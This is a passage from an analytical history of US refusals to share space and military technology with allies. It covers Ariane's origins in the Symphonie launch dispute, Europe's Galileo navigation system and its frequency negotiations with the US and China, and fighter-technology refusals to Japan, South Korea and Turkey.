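ArianeGroup, which now builds the rocket, writes in *The genesis of Ariane 1* that the impetus for the programme was the American refusal to launch Symphonie "without a draconian non-compete clause". Hubert Curien, who headed CNES and later became research minister, also credited Symphonie with helping bring about the decision to build Ariane, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. André Lebeau, another former head of CNES, thought that France could never have obtained the decision if the Americans had sold the two launches without special conditions.

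Krige and Russo are more sceptical about French motives. They write that some people in the French government "remained convinced, or convinced themselves" that they could not rely on America. In their account, Washington's inept handling of Symphonie gave these people a crucial argument for a rocket they already believed in.

The dates support Krige and Russo. ELDO began work on Europa before Johnson approved any policy on foreign communications satellites. France also had its own small rocket, Diamant, and Airbus' *Europe enters the Space Age* calls its success essential to France's credibility when the European programme began. Even stronger evidence is that other governments responded differently to the same information. In 1970 Britain and France heard identical American terms, and each took them as confirmation of the position it already held. West Germany owned half of Symphonie, yet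 it decided that American refusals to launch satellites would be too rare to justify the price of a European rocket. It joined Ariane mainly in exchange for Spacelab.

Lebeau's claim can still be right about Paris. Some French officials opposed the rocket, and its supporters needed a reason to spend the money after Europa's public failure. In December 1971, European governments agreed to prefer a European launcher only if it cost no more than 125% of the American price, but this limit would lapse if the United States ever refused to launch a European satellite. An American refusal would therefore have removed the main economic objection to a French-led rocket.

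NASA did launch both Symphonie satellites, in December 1974 and August 1975, under a June 1974 agreement. Inventing Europe describes the terms as limiting Symphonie to experimental and humanitarian purposes, though the owners could move to operational use if they followed Intelsat's decisions. Washington had therefore offered to help with an experiment but not with a competitor. This counts as a refusal of what France and West Germany had originally wanted, though a milder one than the McMahon Act.

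European governments also gained nothing in the negotiations over Symphonie by deciding to build Ariane. They funded the rocket eleven months before the launch agreement, but the Americans still insisted on their conditions.

### Arianespace and the commercial market

Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, six years and five months after the Brussels bargain and eleven years after NASA's first answer on Symphonie. That flight succeeded, but the second, in May 1980, failed because of unstable combustion in the first stage. A pump failure destroyed the fifth in 1982. Nine of the eleven Ariane 1 rockets launched by 1986 succeeded.

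European companies and CNES founded Arianespace, the world's first company set up to sell launches, in March 1980, when the Ariane rocket had flown only once. It made its first commercial launch in May 1984, for an American customer, GTE Spacenet. By the mid-1990s Arianespace held more than half of the world market for commercial launches.

Intelsat, which the American terms had been meant to protect, became one of Ariane's best customers. Ariane launched its first Intelsat satellite in October 1983. In the press kit for a 2007 launch, Arianespace said that Ariane had carried 38 Intelsat satellites, and more than 60% of the Intelsat satellites then in service. In 2022, Intelsat booked two satellites on the new Ariane 6, according to ASDNews' *Arianespace Ariane 6 to Launch Intelsat Satellites* (2022).

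Ariane owed some of this success to American mistakes. NASA had planned to move almost all American launches to the Shuttle, and orders for older rockets nearly stopped. After the Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, President Reagan took the Shuttle out of the commercial market, and American rocket makers needed several years to recover. European governments also paid for developing each new Ariane, so Arianespace's prices never had to cover the full cost.

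### Back to American rockets

Europe lost its independent access to space for about a year in 2023 and 2024. Russia had withdrawn its Soyuz rockets from French Guiana after invading Ukraine in 2022. Vega C, a smaller European rocket, failed that December. Ariane 5 made its last flight in July 2023, when its replacement was already three years late. Dubois introduced the problem in Aviation Week's *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis* by recalling Symphonie's launch on an American rocket in 1974.

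Europe's own delays and the loss of Russian rockets made it dependent on American launches again. The European Union had satellites waiting for Galileo, its alternative to GPS, and paid SpaceX a reported price of about €180 million to launch four of them from Florida on Falcon 9 rockets, two in April 2024 and two in September. Because Galileo satellites carry sensitive equipment, the EU first had to negotiate a security agreement with Washington. The American government did not require the EU to keep Galileo from competing with GPS.

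Ariane 6 first flew on 9 July 2024, between the two Galileo launches, but its upper stage failed to complete the last part of the mission. It began commercial service in March 2025 and carried two Galileo satellites that December, returning Galileo to a European rocket. Its more powerful version first flew in February 2026, carrying satellites for Amazon.

Europe can again launch its most important satellites itself, but not in large numbers. Ariane 6 flew four times in 2025, while SpaceX's Falcon 9 flew more than 160 times, mostly with reused first stages. Ariane 6 is not reusable, and ESA's members agreed in 2023 to subsidise it by up to €340 million a year.

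Relations with American launch companies have also become less predictable. In September 2026 SpaceX, Blue Origin and other American firms pulled out of a European space summit hosted by President Macron in Paris, less than a week before it opened. SatNews' *U.S. Commercial Launch and Satellite Operators Withdraw from European Space Summit* (2026) reported that the withdrawals followed an intervention by the White House. European governments that still book Falcon 9s now know that the White House can influence whether these companies deal with them, although withdrawing from a conference does not deny Europe a launch.

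## Europe builds Galileo alongside GPS

The satellites that Europe launched on American rockets in 2024 belong to Galileo, its own navigation system. Europe built Galileo even though the United States had never refused it access to the Global Positioning System (GPS), which has stayed free and open to Europeans. Galileo therefore mainly shows that allies will pay to guard against a possible refusal. European governments also wanted a share of a growing industry.

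### How GPS works and how Washington could degrade it

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal, which travels 300 metres per microsecond, took to arrive. With signals from four satellites, it can calculate its latitude, longitude and height, and correct the error in its own cheap clock. If a satellite's time signal is wrong by a third of a microsecond, the measured distance is wrong by 100 metres, so whoever runs the satellites can control how accurate everyone else's position is.

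The US Defense Department built GPS for its own forces and kept the best accuracy for itself. From 25 March 1990, selective availability made the satellites' clock signals fluctuate and slightly falsified the orbits they broadcast, according to the American government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. Civilian receivers were then accurate only to within about 100 metres 95% of the time, while military receivers could remove the errors with a code. The department turned selective availability off in September 1990 for the Gulf War, when many American troops were carrying civilian receivers, and turned it back on in July 1991.

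President Clinton promised in 1996 to end selective availability within ten years, and did so on 1 May 2000. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) reported that the change was expected to bring civilian accuracy to 12 metres. But Clinton also gave Europeans a new reason to worry. He said in the White House's *Statement by the President* (2000) that the military had "demonstrated the capability to selectively deny GPS signals on a regional basis". It could now jam the civilian signal around a war zone and leave the rest of the world with full accuracy.

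*US to shut down GPS in crisis* (2004) reports that President Bush went further in December 2004, ordering the defence secretary to plan for shutting off civilian GPS in certain emergencies.

### Why Europe wanted its own system

In 1998 the European Union decided to pursue its own satellite navigation system. Supporters most often justified it by saying that a foreign military could switch GPS off at will. In *Galileo and GPS*, an analysis for a Washington think tank, Lewis (2004) put the likelihood of this happening to Europe at "nil". He wrote that American officials found the European explanation so implausible that they suspected Europe really wanted commercial advantage or some control over American military operations.

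European officials gave both security and commercial reasons for building Galileo. In a note of January 2002, printed as Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the European Commission's transport department predicted that every European weapon system would use satellite navigation within 20 years, and concluded that Europe would lose its autonomy in defence without Galileo. The department also expected American companies to dominate the market for receivers and eventually threaten manufacturers such as Airbus.

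The same note describes the nearest thing to an actual refusal, when an American company would not sell Europeans the encryption chips for military receivers. It sold only complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price, and the Pentagon said it could not interfere in industrial policy. This was a company's commercial decision rather than a government ban, but it had a similar effect on European manufacturers.

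Clinton ended selective availability almost two years before European governments approved Galileo in March 2002, so the policy itself cannot explain why they paid for the programme. In 1995 an American commission led by James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, had suggested more international involvement in GPS, but the air force kept control. A share in running GPS might not have satisfied the Europeans, though. Lewis doubted that a better offer would have overcome Europe's political wish for independence.

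Japan also relied on GPS and faced the same possible cut-off, but it did not seek a complete system of its own. In 1998 it agreed with Clinton to cooperate on satellite navigation, and its planned satellites would improve GPS reception in Japan and nearby parts of Asia without offering a military service. European leaders had another reason to want their own system, because they saw space as a test of whether Europe could act as an equal of the United States. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned Galileo, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*.

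### The Wolfowitz letter

Washington first argued that Europe did not need Galileo because the United States was modernising GPS. Lewis thought this argument was unconvincing because the modernisation was too slow and uncertain. On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, made a military argument against Galileo in a letter to European defence ministers.

Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes the letter at length. Wolfowitz asked the defence ministers to pass on his concerns to their transport ministers, who were due to discuss Galileo on 7 December. The transport ministers failed to agree, and a summit a week later put off the decision until March. The letter may not have caused the delay, since several governments, including Britain's and Germany's, already doubted that Galileo was worth the money.

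Wolfowitz was worried that Galileo's signals would overlap with American ones. The United States planned a new encrypted military signal, the M-code, on frequencies away from those of the civilian GPS signal. Navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, which makes them easy to jam. In a war, American forces wanted to jam every signal an enemy might use while still using the M-code themselves. But Galileo's designers planned to put their own encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), on the same frequencies as the M-code, so American forces could not jam the PRS without also jamming the M-code.

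The Commission replied that no country owns the frequencies, and that international rules let Galileo share them as long as it did not interfere with GPS. The PRS would be encrypted and open only to users European governments had approved, such as police and emergency services, so an enemy could not use it. The Commission also accused Washington of trying to protect its "world monopoly" on secure navigation.

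Encryption was a reasonable answer to the fear of terrorists using the PRS, but it required Washington to trust Europe's choice of users, and some American officials did not. US Embassy Rome's *Galileo*, a confidential cable that later became public, records that one of them said at a meeting in Rome in July 2003 that France might want the overlap so it could sell other countries guided weapons that used a signal the Americans could not jam. The Italians replied that no country was acting maliciously.

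American pressure continued after the letter. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld raised Galileo with his British counterpart in June 2002, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2002). Europe's leaders had already approved the programme at a summit in Barcelona in March. Lewis thought such appeals wrongly assumed that European defence ministries had as much influence over civilian policy as the Pentagon had in Washington. He added that they often backfired when Europeans found them heavy-handed. This appeal also gave Chirac and the Commission an example of the American interference they were warning about.

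### The settlement of June 2004

By 2003 the American government had accepted that it could not stop Galileo. Washington first proposed that Galileo become part of GPS, then settled for two separate but compatible systems. Its chief negotiator, Ralph Braibanti, told the Italians in Rome that the United States accepted Galileo "as a reality" but could not accept the overlap. The Italian diplomat Gianfranco Aragona answered that Galileo's services had to be sold, and that the possibility of selective jamming was a commercial problem as well as a political one. The Italian defence minister, however, told embassy staff that one GPS was enough.

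The negotiators solved the problem by changing how the signals spread their power across frequencies. All the disputed signals are centred on 1,575.42 MHz, but binary offset carrier (BOC) modulation moves most of a signal's power into two humps, one on either side of the centre. The first number in a BOC label, multiplied by 1.023 MHz, is roughly each hump's distance from the centre. The M-code uses BOC(10,5), so its humps are about 10 MHz from the centre. The agreement put the PRS at BOC(15,2.5), about 15 MHz out, and Galileo's open signal at BOC(1,1), about 1 MHz out.

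Europe had wanted BOC(1.5,1.5) for the open signal because it would have been more accurate. According to CORDIS's *EU and US fail to agree on interoperability of satellite navigation systems*, American officials objected that jamming this signal would also disrupt the M-code. Europe gave up BOC(1.5,1.5), and in return the United States agreed to use BOC(1,1) for a future civilian GPS signal. Manufacturers could then cheaply make a single receiver that used both systems.

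Under the new arrangement, an army that broadcasts noise close to the centre frequency can block the open signals of both systems without losing its own secure signal. Amos (2004) explained in *EU-US strike sat-navigation deal* that either side could now jam the other's signal on a battlefield without shutting down the whole system. The secure signals no longer overlap either, so American forces could in principle jam the PRS while using the M-code. Europe had therefore accepted that the United States could deny it Galileo in a war zone, but no American official could switch Galileo off across all of Europe.

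The two sides signed the agreement on 26 June 2004. Times Higher Education's *U.S., EU to Sign Landmark GPS-Galileo Agreement* (2004) quotes the European negotiator Heinz Hilbrecht on what Europe had gained. If one system broke down or its owner shut it off for security reasons, he said, a user with a combined receiver "would not even realize".

Washington also gained a lasting say in Galileo's design. The *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (EUR-Lex, 2011) requires each side to notify the other before changing its signals. The other side has three months to object, and an objection leads to consultations on whether the change meets classified security criteria. At first, only the United States and the European countries that had a security agreement with it had full access to the criteria, while Commission staff working on Galileo could see some of the documents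 only under restrictions. Neither side may pass the other's technology to a third country without permission. The same rules bind the United States on GPS, which gives Europe the equal terms that Britain and France never got for nuclear weapons.

AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007) reports that the United States supplied Europe with caesium atomic clocks, normally under very tight export control, as part of an undisclosed trade behind the agreement.

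The prospect of Galileo may already have improved the GPS service available to Europeans. Lewis believed that Clinton ended selective availability, the deliberate degrading of the civilian signal, early partly because of Galileo, since the White House feared that continuing it would encourage other countries to build their own systems. In his statement, Clinton instead cited the benefits to transport, science and business, and the new ability to deny GPS regionally. He had also set a 2006 deadline for ending the practice before the EU decided to pursue Galileo, so Galileo can explain at most why he acted six years early.

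European influence is easier to see in what followed. At an informal workshop in Munich in 2005, European engineers persuaded their American counterparts within a day to adopt a better common signal, according to a European negotiator's account in Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*. The new signal cut one standard measure of tracking error from about 10 centimetres to 6. The United States and the European Union announced the final design in July 2007 (*United States and the European Union Announce Final Design*, 2007). Two months later, Washington said its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to use selective availability, according to the American government's *Selective Availability*.

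Building Ariane had not won Europe better terms for Symphonie. But Galileo gave European governments something to bargain with before they had launched any satellites, because the United States wanted Europeans to keep using GPS and needed Galileo's designers to move their signals.

### Costs, delays and first services

In 2000 the Commission expected to spend €3.33 billion on designing, developing and deploying Galileo. A private company was supposed to pay for much of the deployment and then run the system, earning money from paid services. Consultants for the EU predicted that Galileo would yield about $13 billion by 2020. Lewis pointed out that nobody knew how Galileo's precise paid signal would compete with the less precise but free GPS signal, which Clinton had already made much more accurate.

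The companies bidding to run Galileo would not take that risk, and their talks with the EU collapsed in 2007. The EU took over the full cost and filled the gap with unspent money from its farm budget, according to MundoGEO's *EU satnav ill conceived* (2009). The same article reports that the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, later judged the partnership plan "inadequately prepared and conceived". The failed talks set the technical work back five years, and the estimated cost of the development phase rose from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion, according to Science|Business' *Stay away from big infrastructure projects, Commission told*.

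In *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009), the European Court of Auditors also blamed Galileo's management, calling it inadequate and telling the Commission to strengthen it considerably. By then Galileo was €2.25 billion over the original projection, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Lambastes Galileo Satellite Navigation Program*. ELDO had suffered from similarly weak management in the 1960s.

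Under international rules, Europe would have lost its claim to Galileo's frequencies if it had not used them by 2006. A British company, Surrey Satellite Technology, built a test satellite called GIOVE-A mainly to hold that claim. It was launched on 28 December 2005 and began transmitting two weeks later, which met the deadline.

Galileo's first operational satellites launched in October 2011, and the Commission declared the first services open on 15 December 2016. That was 14 years and nine months after the Barcelona summit and eight years after the original target of 2008.

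The French Court of Auditors estimated that the cost had risen from $5 billion to $14.2 billion, according to Spatial Source's *Galileo over budget, 13 years behind schedule*. These figures may not cover the same work as the €3.33 billion of 2000, but on either baseline the cost at least roughly tripled. Still, $14.2 billion, spread over about two decades, equaled about 0.1% of the EU's GDP for one year. The EU could easily afford Galileo, and most of the delay came from arguments over who would pay and who was in charge.

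A navigation system also needs new satellites and ground equipment for as long as it operates. LSE's *Britain will be scrambling hard to put Galileo at the centre* (2018) put the planned budget for 2021–27 at another $9.7 billion.

Galileo now works well. It typically gives ordinary users a position accurate to about a metre, somewhat better than civilian GPS. Since January 2023, a free correction service has offered accuracy of about 20 centimetres to suitable receivers. Most new phones combine Galileo with GPS. Europe built Galileo in case it lost GPS, but GPS has also served as a backup for Galileo. In July 2019, a fault in Galileo's ground equipment interrupted its navigation service for almost a week, and phones carried on with GPS and other systems.

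### China's part in Galileo

Europe invited other countries to join Galileo, partly for their money and partly to show that it led a world project. China, the most important of them, agreed in 2003 to contribute €200 million, and in October 2004 it joined the body managing Galileo's development. About €70 million was for the development phase, according to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe*. SpaceNews reported that almost all of the €200 million would be spent inside China, on ground equipment and on building up a Chinese navigation industry.

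The partnership broke down over access to the PRS, the secure signal, which China wanted to use but Europe reserved for European governments. Europe's 2004 agreement with the United States also barred it from sharing American technology with China. When private financing collapsed and the EU took over Galileo, China lost its remaining role in major decisions. A Chinese space official later told a European audience, "we were invited, and then we were uninvited", according to Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*.

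China was already developing its own navigation system, BeiDou, before it was excluded from Galileo, and had launched three satellites for a regional service in 2000 and 2003. In the mid-2000s it told European officials that it would expand BeiDou into a global system, then known in English as Compass. Exclusion probably removed any reason to limit the programme. Lewis had warned in 2004 that China would use the partnership to learn from Europe's experience. How much it learned is hard to measure, but most of the money it had promised was to go to Chinese industry.

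China then planned to broadcast an encrypted BeiDou signal on frequencies that overlapped with the PRS, creating the same problem for Europe that Europe had nearly created for the United States. By late 2008 China was refusing to change frequencies. The Space Review's *Galileo and the Chinese* warned that the overlap would make the PRS "pretty much useless for military purposes" without Chinese permission, since Europe could not jam the Chinese signal without harming its own. Europeans had told Washington in 2002 that nobody owned the frequencies, and Beijing now made the same argument to them. In The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009), a Chinese professor said that China would not trade the frequency if it had unique military advantages.

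China joined Galileo as a junior partner but completed its own system, BeiDou, before Europe completed Galileo. BeiDou offered a regional service across Asia from December 2012, and China completed the global constellation in June 2020.

### Britain loses the secure signal

Britain contributed close to €1.5 billion to Galileo over about 25 years, according to GeoConnexion's *UK GNSS* (2020). Early in 2018, after voting to leave the European Union, it learned that it would become a "third country" with only limited access to Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS). This time the EU, rather than the United States, restricted an ally's access, under security rules that Britain had helped to write as a member.

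The European offer let Britain use the PRS but not take an active part in developing it, according to Reaction's *Britain's 400 million satellite gamble in trouble*. Theresa May's government turned the offer down because British armed forces would have depended on a system whose workings British engineers could not inspect, and British companies would have lost secure contracts. Under current rules British forces do not use Galileo at all, but phones and other civilian devices in Britain still receive its open signal, according to the UK government's *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme*.

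Theresa May's government set aside £92 million in 2018 to study a British satellite navigation system, which might have cost £5 billion in total, according to *UK government reboots independent GPS plans* (Tyson, 2020). The UK Space Agency was to spend 18 months on the study. Boris Johnson's government closed the programme on 30 September 2020. The blog post *Beam me up, Scotty!* (2020) reports that the government had spent £64 million by then and that the agency had taken a six-year lease on central London offices for the staff.

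The UK government said the study had developed British expertise in spacecraft and antenna design, so the money was not wholly wasted. But the £64 million spent was little more than 1% of the projected cost of the satellite system, and Britain never committed to building it. The study may have been useful as a bargaining threat while Britain was negotiating its departure from the EU, although the EU did not change its terms.

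Britain had the engineers to build a system, as GIOVE-A had shown, and a prime minister who wanted one. It was also far richer than in 1947, when Attlee's ministers chose to make an atomic bomb. But the United States was not offering Britain bombs then, whereas in 2020 it was still giving British forces access to the encrypted military signal of GPS. Britain would have spent £5 billion on a third source of signals it could already get from the United States and, in part, from the EU. When the programme closed, SpaceWatch.Global (2020) reported that some British officials wanted to rejoin Galileo instead. The government looked for cheaper alternatives, and the successor described in the UK government's *Space Based PNT Programme* began by sharing just over £2 million among six companies.

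## Fighter aircraft refused to Japan, South Korea and Turkey

The United States sells fighter aircraft to many of its allies, so its refusals usually cover a particular model or component while other sales continue. A modern fighter combines parts from hundreds of suppliers, so an ally that learns to make one part may still need American permission to use the others. Since 1997, the United States has refused a model or component to each of Japan, South Korea and Turkey. All three now have their own fighter programmes but still fly American aircraft.

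### Japan and the F-22

Lockheed Martin built the F-22 Raptor to defeat Soviet fighters, with a shape and surface that make it hard to detect by radar. Within weeks of its first flight in September 1997, Congress had barred the government from spending money to approve or license its sale abroad. The ban, known as the Obey amendment after the congressman who wrote it, applied to all foreign governments, not only Japan. It reappeared in some form in every annual defence spending law for at least a decade, according to *Raptor Roulette* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

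Japan lobbied hardest for an exception to the ban on F-22 exports. It wanted the aircraft to replace its ageing F-4 Phantoms, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Support the Development of an Allied Variant of the F-22A*, which argued for lifting the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009) sets out the arguments on both sides. The American air force wanted 381 F-22s but had money for only 183, and Japanese orders would have kept the factory open. Opponents feared a leak because Japanese military personnel had leaked secret data on Aegis, an American naval air-defence system, in 2002. Some also worried that Japanese companies would use the technology in commercial products, or that the sale would start an arms race with Japan's neighbours.

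A House bill for the 2007 budget would have repealed the ban on exporting the F-22, but the ban's supporters kept it in the final law. In 2009 Japan was reportedly willing to pay for an export version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raising Hope with the Rising Sun*. By then the Obama administration had decided to stop buying F-22s, and the last one left the factory in December 2011. That month Japan chose the F-35, a newer American stealth fighter. It now plans to buy 147, more than any other foreign customer.

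The F-35 was easier to export because Lockheed Martin had designed it for several countries from the start. Japan could have joined as a development partner, but its own ban on arms exports kept it out, so it bought the aircraft as an ordinary customer.

Japan was also studying its own stealth aircraft while it still hoped to buy F-22s. In 2005 its defence ministry sent a full-size model to France to measure how well it reflected radar. Mitsubishi then built a small, unarmed demonstrator, the X-2, which first flew in April 2016. The project cost about 39 billion yen (roughly $350 million) and gave Japanese engineers experience with stealth and with a domestic jet engine, but the ministry never intended the X-2 to enter service.

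Japan next has to replace its F-2 fighters, which it developed with the United States from the late 1980s and based on the American F-16. Washington withheld the F-16's flight-control software, so Japanese engineers had to write their own. In 2020 Japan picked Lockheed Martin to help with the F-2's successor. But it wanted to be free to modify the new aircraft without American approval, and in December 2022 it joined Britain and Italy in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) instead. The Pentagon publicly supported the decision.

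The three partners want GCAP in service by 2035. At the Farnborough Airshow in July 2026 they were still showing a model, which is pictured in Breaking Defense's *Turkish Aerospace CEO* (2026). Rolls-Royce, Japan's IHI and Italy's Avio Aero are developing the engine, although the American company GE owns Avio Aero. GCAP should depend less on American parts than either the South Korean or the Turkish fighter. The F-22 ban is at most a distant cause of GCAP, because Japan first responded to the ban by ordering another American aircraft.

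### South Korea and the radar

President Kim Dae-jung announced in 2001 that South Korea would develop its own fighter, later called KF-X and then KF-21. Budget delays and feasibility reviews held up the start of development until December 2015, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's homegrown KF-21 fighter makes 1st sortie to mark delivery* (2026). By then South Korea had agreed to buy 40 F-35s, and Lockheed Martin had offered 21 technologies for the Korean fighter as part of the deal.

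South Korea wanted four more technologies. The most important was an active electronically scanned array (AESA) radar, which steers its beam electronically through many small transmitters instead of turning a dish, so it can follow several targets at once. The others were a sensor that detects the heat of enemy engines and missiles, a device for tracking targets, and a jammer. Lockheed Martin had promised only to consult the American government about these, according to Defense News' *Tech transfer hobbles South Korea's fighter program* (2015). South Korea therefore ordered the F-35 without any assurance that it would get the technologies.

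The American government refused to transfer F-35 technology to South Korea in April 2015, citing the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the main American rules on weapons exports, according to Defense News' *Seoul debates best strategy to acquire AESA radar* (2015). DefenseMirror's *US Rejects F-35 Technology Transfer To South Korea Citing Security Concerns* reported that a South Korean procurement official gave security as the reason. That October the South Korean defence minister asked again and promised to keep the technologies from third countries, but his American counterpart, Ashton Carter, refused. A Korean editorial, translated by Watching America as *Do You Still Have More To Say after Getting Denied*, counted this as the third refusal in six months.

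South Korea had been working on an AESA radar since 2006, nine years before the refusal. The Korea Times' *F-35 technologies crucial for future air warfare* (2015) reported that the country's Agency for Defense Development (ADD) and the company LIG Nex1 had not yet found a way to remove the heat the radar generates. The heat sensor and the tracking device were further along, though still some way from being ready for combat. ADD showed trial versions of both at a Seoul exhibition in October 2015, according to a JoongAng Ilbo report that the blog Pacific Sentinel (2015) reposted.

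In 2016 ADD chose another South Korean company, now called Hanwha Systems, to build the radar. The Israeli company Elta helped test it. Hanwha finished the first prototype in August 2020, ahead of the late 2020 date that FlightGlobal had reported. The radar first flew on a KF-21 in March 2023, almost eight years after the refusal and 17 years after the research began. Its development budget was somewhat under 400 billion won (a little over $300 million), about 2% of the 18.4 trillion won South Korea expected to spend on the whole fighter programme.

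The radar did not delay the aircraft much. The KF-21 first flew on 19 July 2022, and six prototypes made about 1,600 test flights without a major accident, according to 吳's *25年磨一劍！韓國「紫鷹」正式入列 首架自製量產KF-21交付* ("25 years in the making") (2026). In 2015, South Korea planned to start production in 2025, and its air force received the first production aircraft on 22 September 2026. The air force plans to reach full readiness in the second half of 2027, according to Portal Obronny's *Korea Południowa wprowadza KF-21 Boramae. Pierwszy seryjny myśliwiec dostarczony* (2026). The manufacturer, Korea Aerospace Industries, expects to build 40 by 2028 and another 80, with long-range missiles for attacking ground targets, by 2032.

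The refusal removed the option of copying an American radar, which committed South Korea to finishing its own. The fighter programme was already 14 years old by then, and the radar research had also begun before the refusal.

### Turkey and the F-35

Unlike Japan and South Korea, Turkey was a development partner in the F-35. It joined the programme in 1999, contributed $175 million and planned to buy 100 aircraft, and Turkish companies made more than 900 of the parts. Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia* describes how the partnership ended. Turkey had spent years looking for a long-range air-defence system and said that Western suppliers never offered acceptable terms. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400 from Russia for about $2.5 billion. Washington approved a sale of the American Patriot system only in December 2018, a year after Turkey finalised the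 Russian purchase.

The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and the Trump administration removed Turkey from the F-35 programme five days later. The White House said the F-35 could not coexist with a Russian "intelligence collection platform", according to SpaceWar's *US confirms Turkey blocked from F-35 program after Russian missile purchase* (2019). American officials feared that an S-400 radar operating near F-35s would show Russia how to detect them. The Turkish Foreign Ministry called this claim baseless and complained that Washington had ignored its proposal for a working group including NATO.

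The security concern was plausible, but the Trump administration was also punishing Turkey for buying Russian weapons. In December 2020 it imposed sanctions under a law meant to deter such purchases, restricting export licences for Turkey's defence procurement agency. The Pentagon estimated that Turkish companies would lose more than $9 billion in F-35 contracts, and the United States had to find new suppliers for the parts they made.

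President Trump now wants to readmit Turkey, but Congress made this harder in December 2019 by writing the refusal into law. The president can waive the restrictions only 90 days after the secretaries of state and defence certify that Turkey no longer possesses the S-400 or any of its equipment. Moving the missiles abroad while still owning them is not enough. In July 2026 Trump said at a NATO summit in Ankara that he would lift the sanctions (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). Two weeks later the State Department told Congress that Turkey had not met the conditions for buying F-35s.

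On 1 December Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400s. "We're going to get Turkey the F-35s," he said (Holland and Pamuk, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*, 2026). But Turkey was still looking for a country to take the missiles, and Russia says it must approve any transfer. Even a certification in December would not allow a waiver until March, after the Democrats take control of Congress. Israel also opposes the sale, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump says Turkey agreed to scrap Russian S-400s* (2026).

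If Turkey is readmitted to the F-35 programme, its work on its own fighter will probably have played little part. Holland and Pamuk attribute the improvement in relations largely to the rapport between Trump and President Erdoğan. Washington requires Turkey to give up the Russian missiles first, and the Turkish fighter is too far from service to replace the F-35.

### American engines and a second refusal

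Turkey launched its KAAN fighter program in 2016, three years before it lost the F-35. That loss made the KAAN more important, but the KAAN could not fill the gap quickly. In October 2025 Turkey ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain for up to £8 billion because it could not get F-35s, according to Grosswald (2026). By then, the KAAN's first prototype had flown twice, in February and May 2024, for a total of 27 minutes. The next prototype was due to fly by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *KAAN prototype's first flight targeted by year-end*.

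Both the KF-21 and the KAAN use American engines. South Korea chose GE's F414 in 2016, a year after the radar refusal (GE Aerospace, *GE Aviation's F414 engine selected to power South Korea's KF-X fighter*). The KAAN uses GE's F110. Engines are harder to replace than most other parts because very few companies can make fighter-engine turbine blades, which must survive thousands of hours in gas hotter than their own melting point. Britain had accepted a similar dependence when it put American missiles in its own submarines, but it got a treaty covering their supply, whereas Turkey needed a new export licence.

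Washington refused Turkey a second time by holding up engines for its KAAN fighter. *Was Erdogan unaware Turkey's bid to build a world-class fighter jet*, published by bne IntelliNews, reported that the Turkish foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, complained in September 2025 that Congress was holding up the engines and that the licences had been "suspended". Turkish Minute's *Turkish officials clash over engine supply for KAAN fighter jet* reported that the head of the procurement agency contradicted him. Turkey already had ten engines for its prototypes, so it could continue testing, but it could not begin full production without more.

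The Trump administration relented in June 2026, when it notified Congress that it would license more than $700 million worth of engines (WAM, *US moves ahead with $700 million jet engine sale to Türkiye*, 2026). Nine members of Congress tried to stop the sale, but neither chamber voted on their resolution before the 15-day review ended on 9 July (Hasasu and Gokmen, *US F110 jet engine sale to Türkiye to proceed*, 2026). Turkey therefore regained access to engines before access to F-35s. The engine sale could go ahead unless Congress blocked it, while the F-35 law requires Turkey to meet specific conditions first.

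South Korea has had an easier time, though it also faced a second round of American resistance. In November 2015 the United States delayed the transfer of 21 technologies that Lockheed Martin had already offered and insisted on negotiating each one, according to Donga Ilbo's *Does President Park Know the Intent Behind US Refusal of Technology Transfer* (2015). The State Department approved them within weeks but still withheld the other four, according to DefenseMirror's *US To Support S. Korea's KF-X Stealth Fighter Program* (2015). South Korea's earlier T-50 trainer also contains many American parts, which may have given the United States influence over where it could fly. In 2014 the air force's display team cancelled an appearance in China, and 50SKYSHADES's *The complicated conception of KFX* cites media reports that the United States had objected.

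Turkey is designing its own engine, the TF35000, which should be ready in 2032, according to Breaking Defense. The head of Turkish Aerospace, Mehmet Demiroğlu, said in July 2026 that the air force would receive its first KAANs by 2028, but also that full production was at least two and a half years away, which means early 2029 at the earliest. Either way, the first aircraft will need American engines. Turkey is buying 80 of them, enough for 40 twin-engined fighters without spares. Its air force has ordered 20 KAANs and Indonesia has ordered 48, so unless the TF35000 is ready in time, Turkey will need more American engines and American permission to re-export them.

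## Allies that did not build, and what set them apart

The McMahon Act kept American nuclear weapons information from every ally, but only Britain and France built a bomb. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) lists the countries other than the superpowers that had a nuclear weapons programme, or plants that could make fissile material, between 1945 and 2012. Thirteen of them were American treaty allies, and six of those had weapons programmes (Argentina, Australia, Britain, France, South Korea and Taiwan). A history of only Britain and France therefore leaves out most of the allies that could have tried to build a bomb.

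Even this count depends on what qualifies as a weapons programme. West Germany is not counted as having had one, although it agreed to work on nuclear weapons with France and Italy. Lanoszka also warns that some of the dates are debatable.

### Canada

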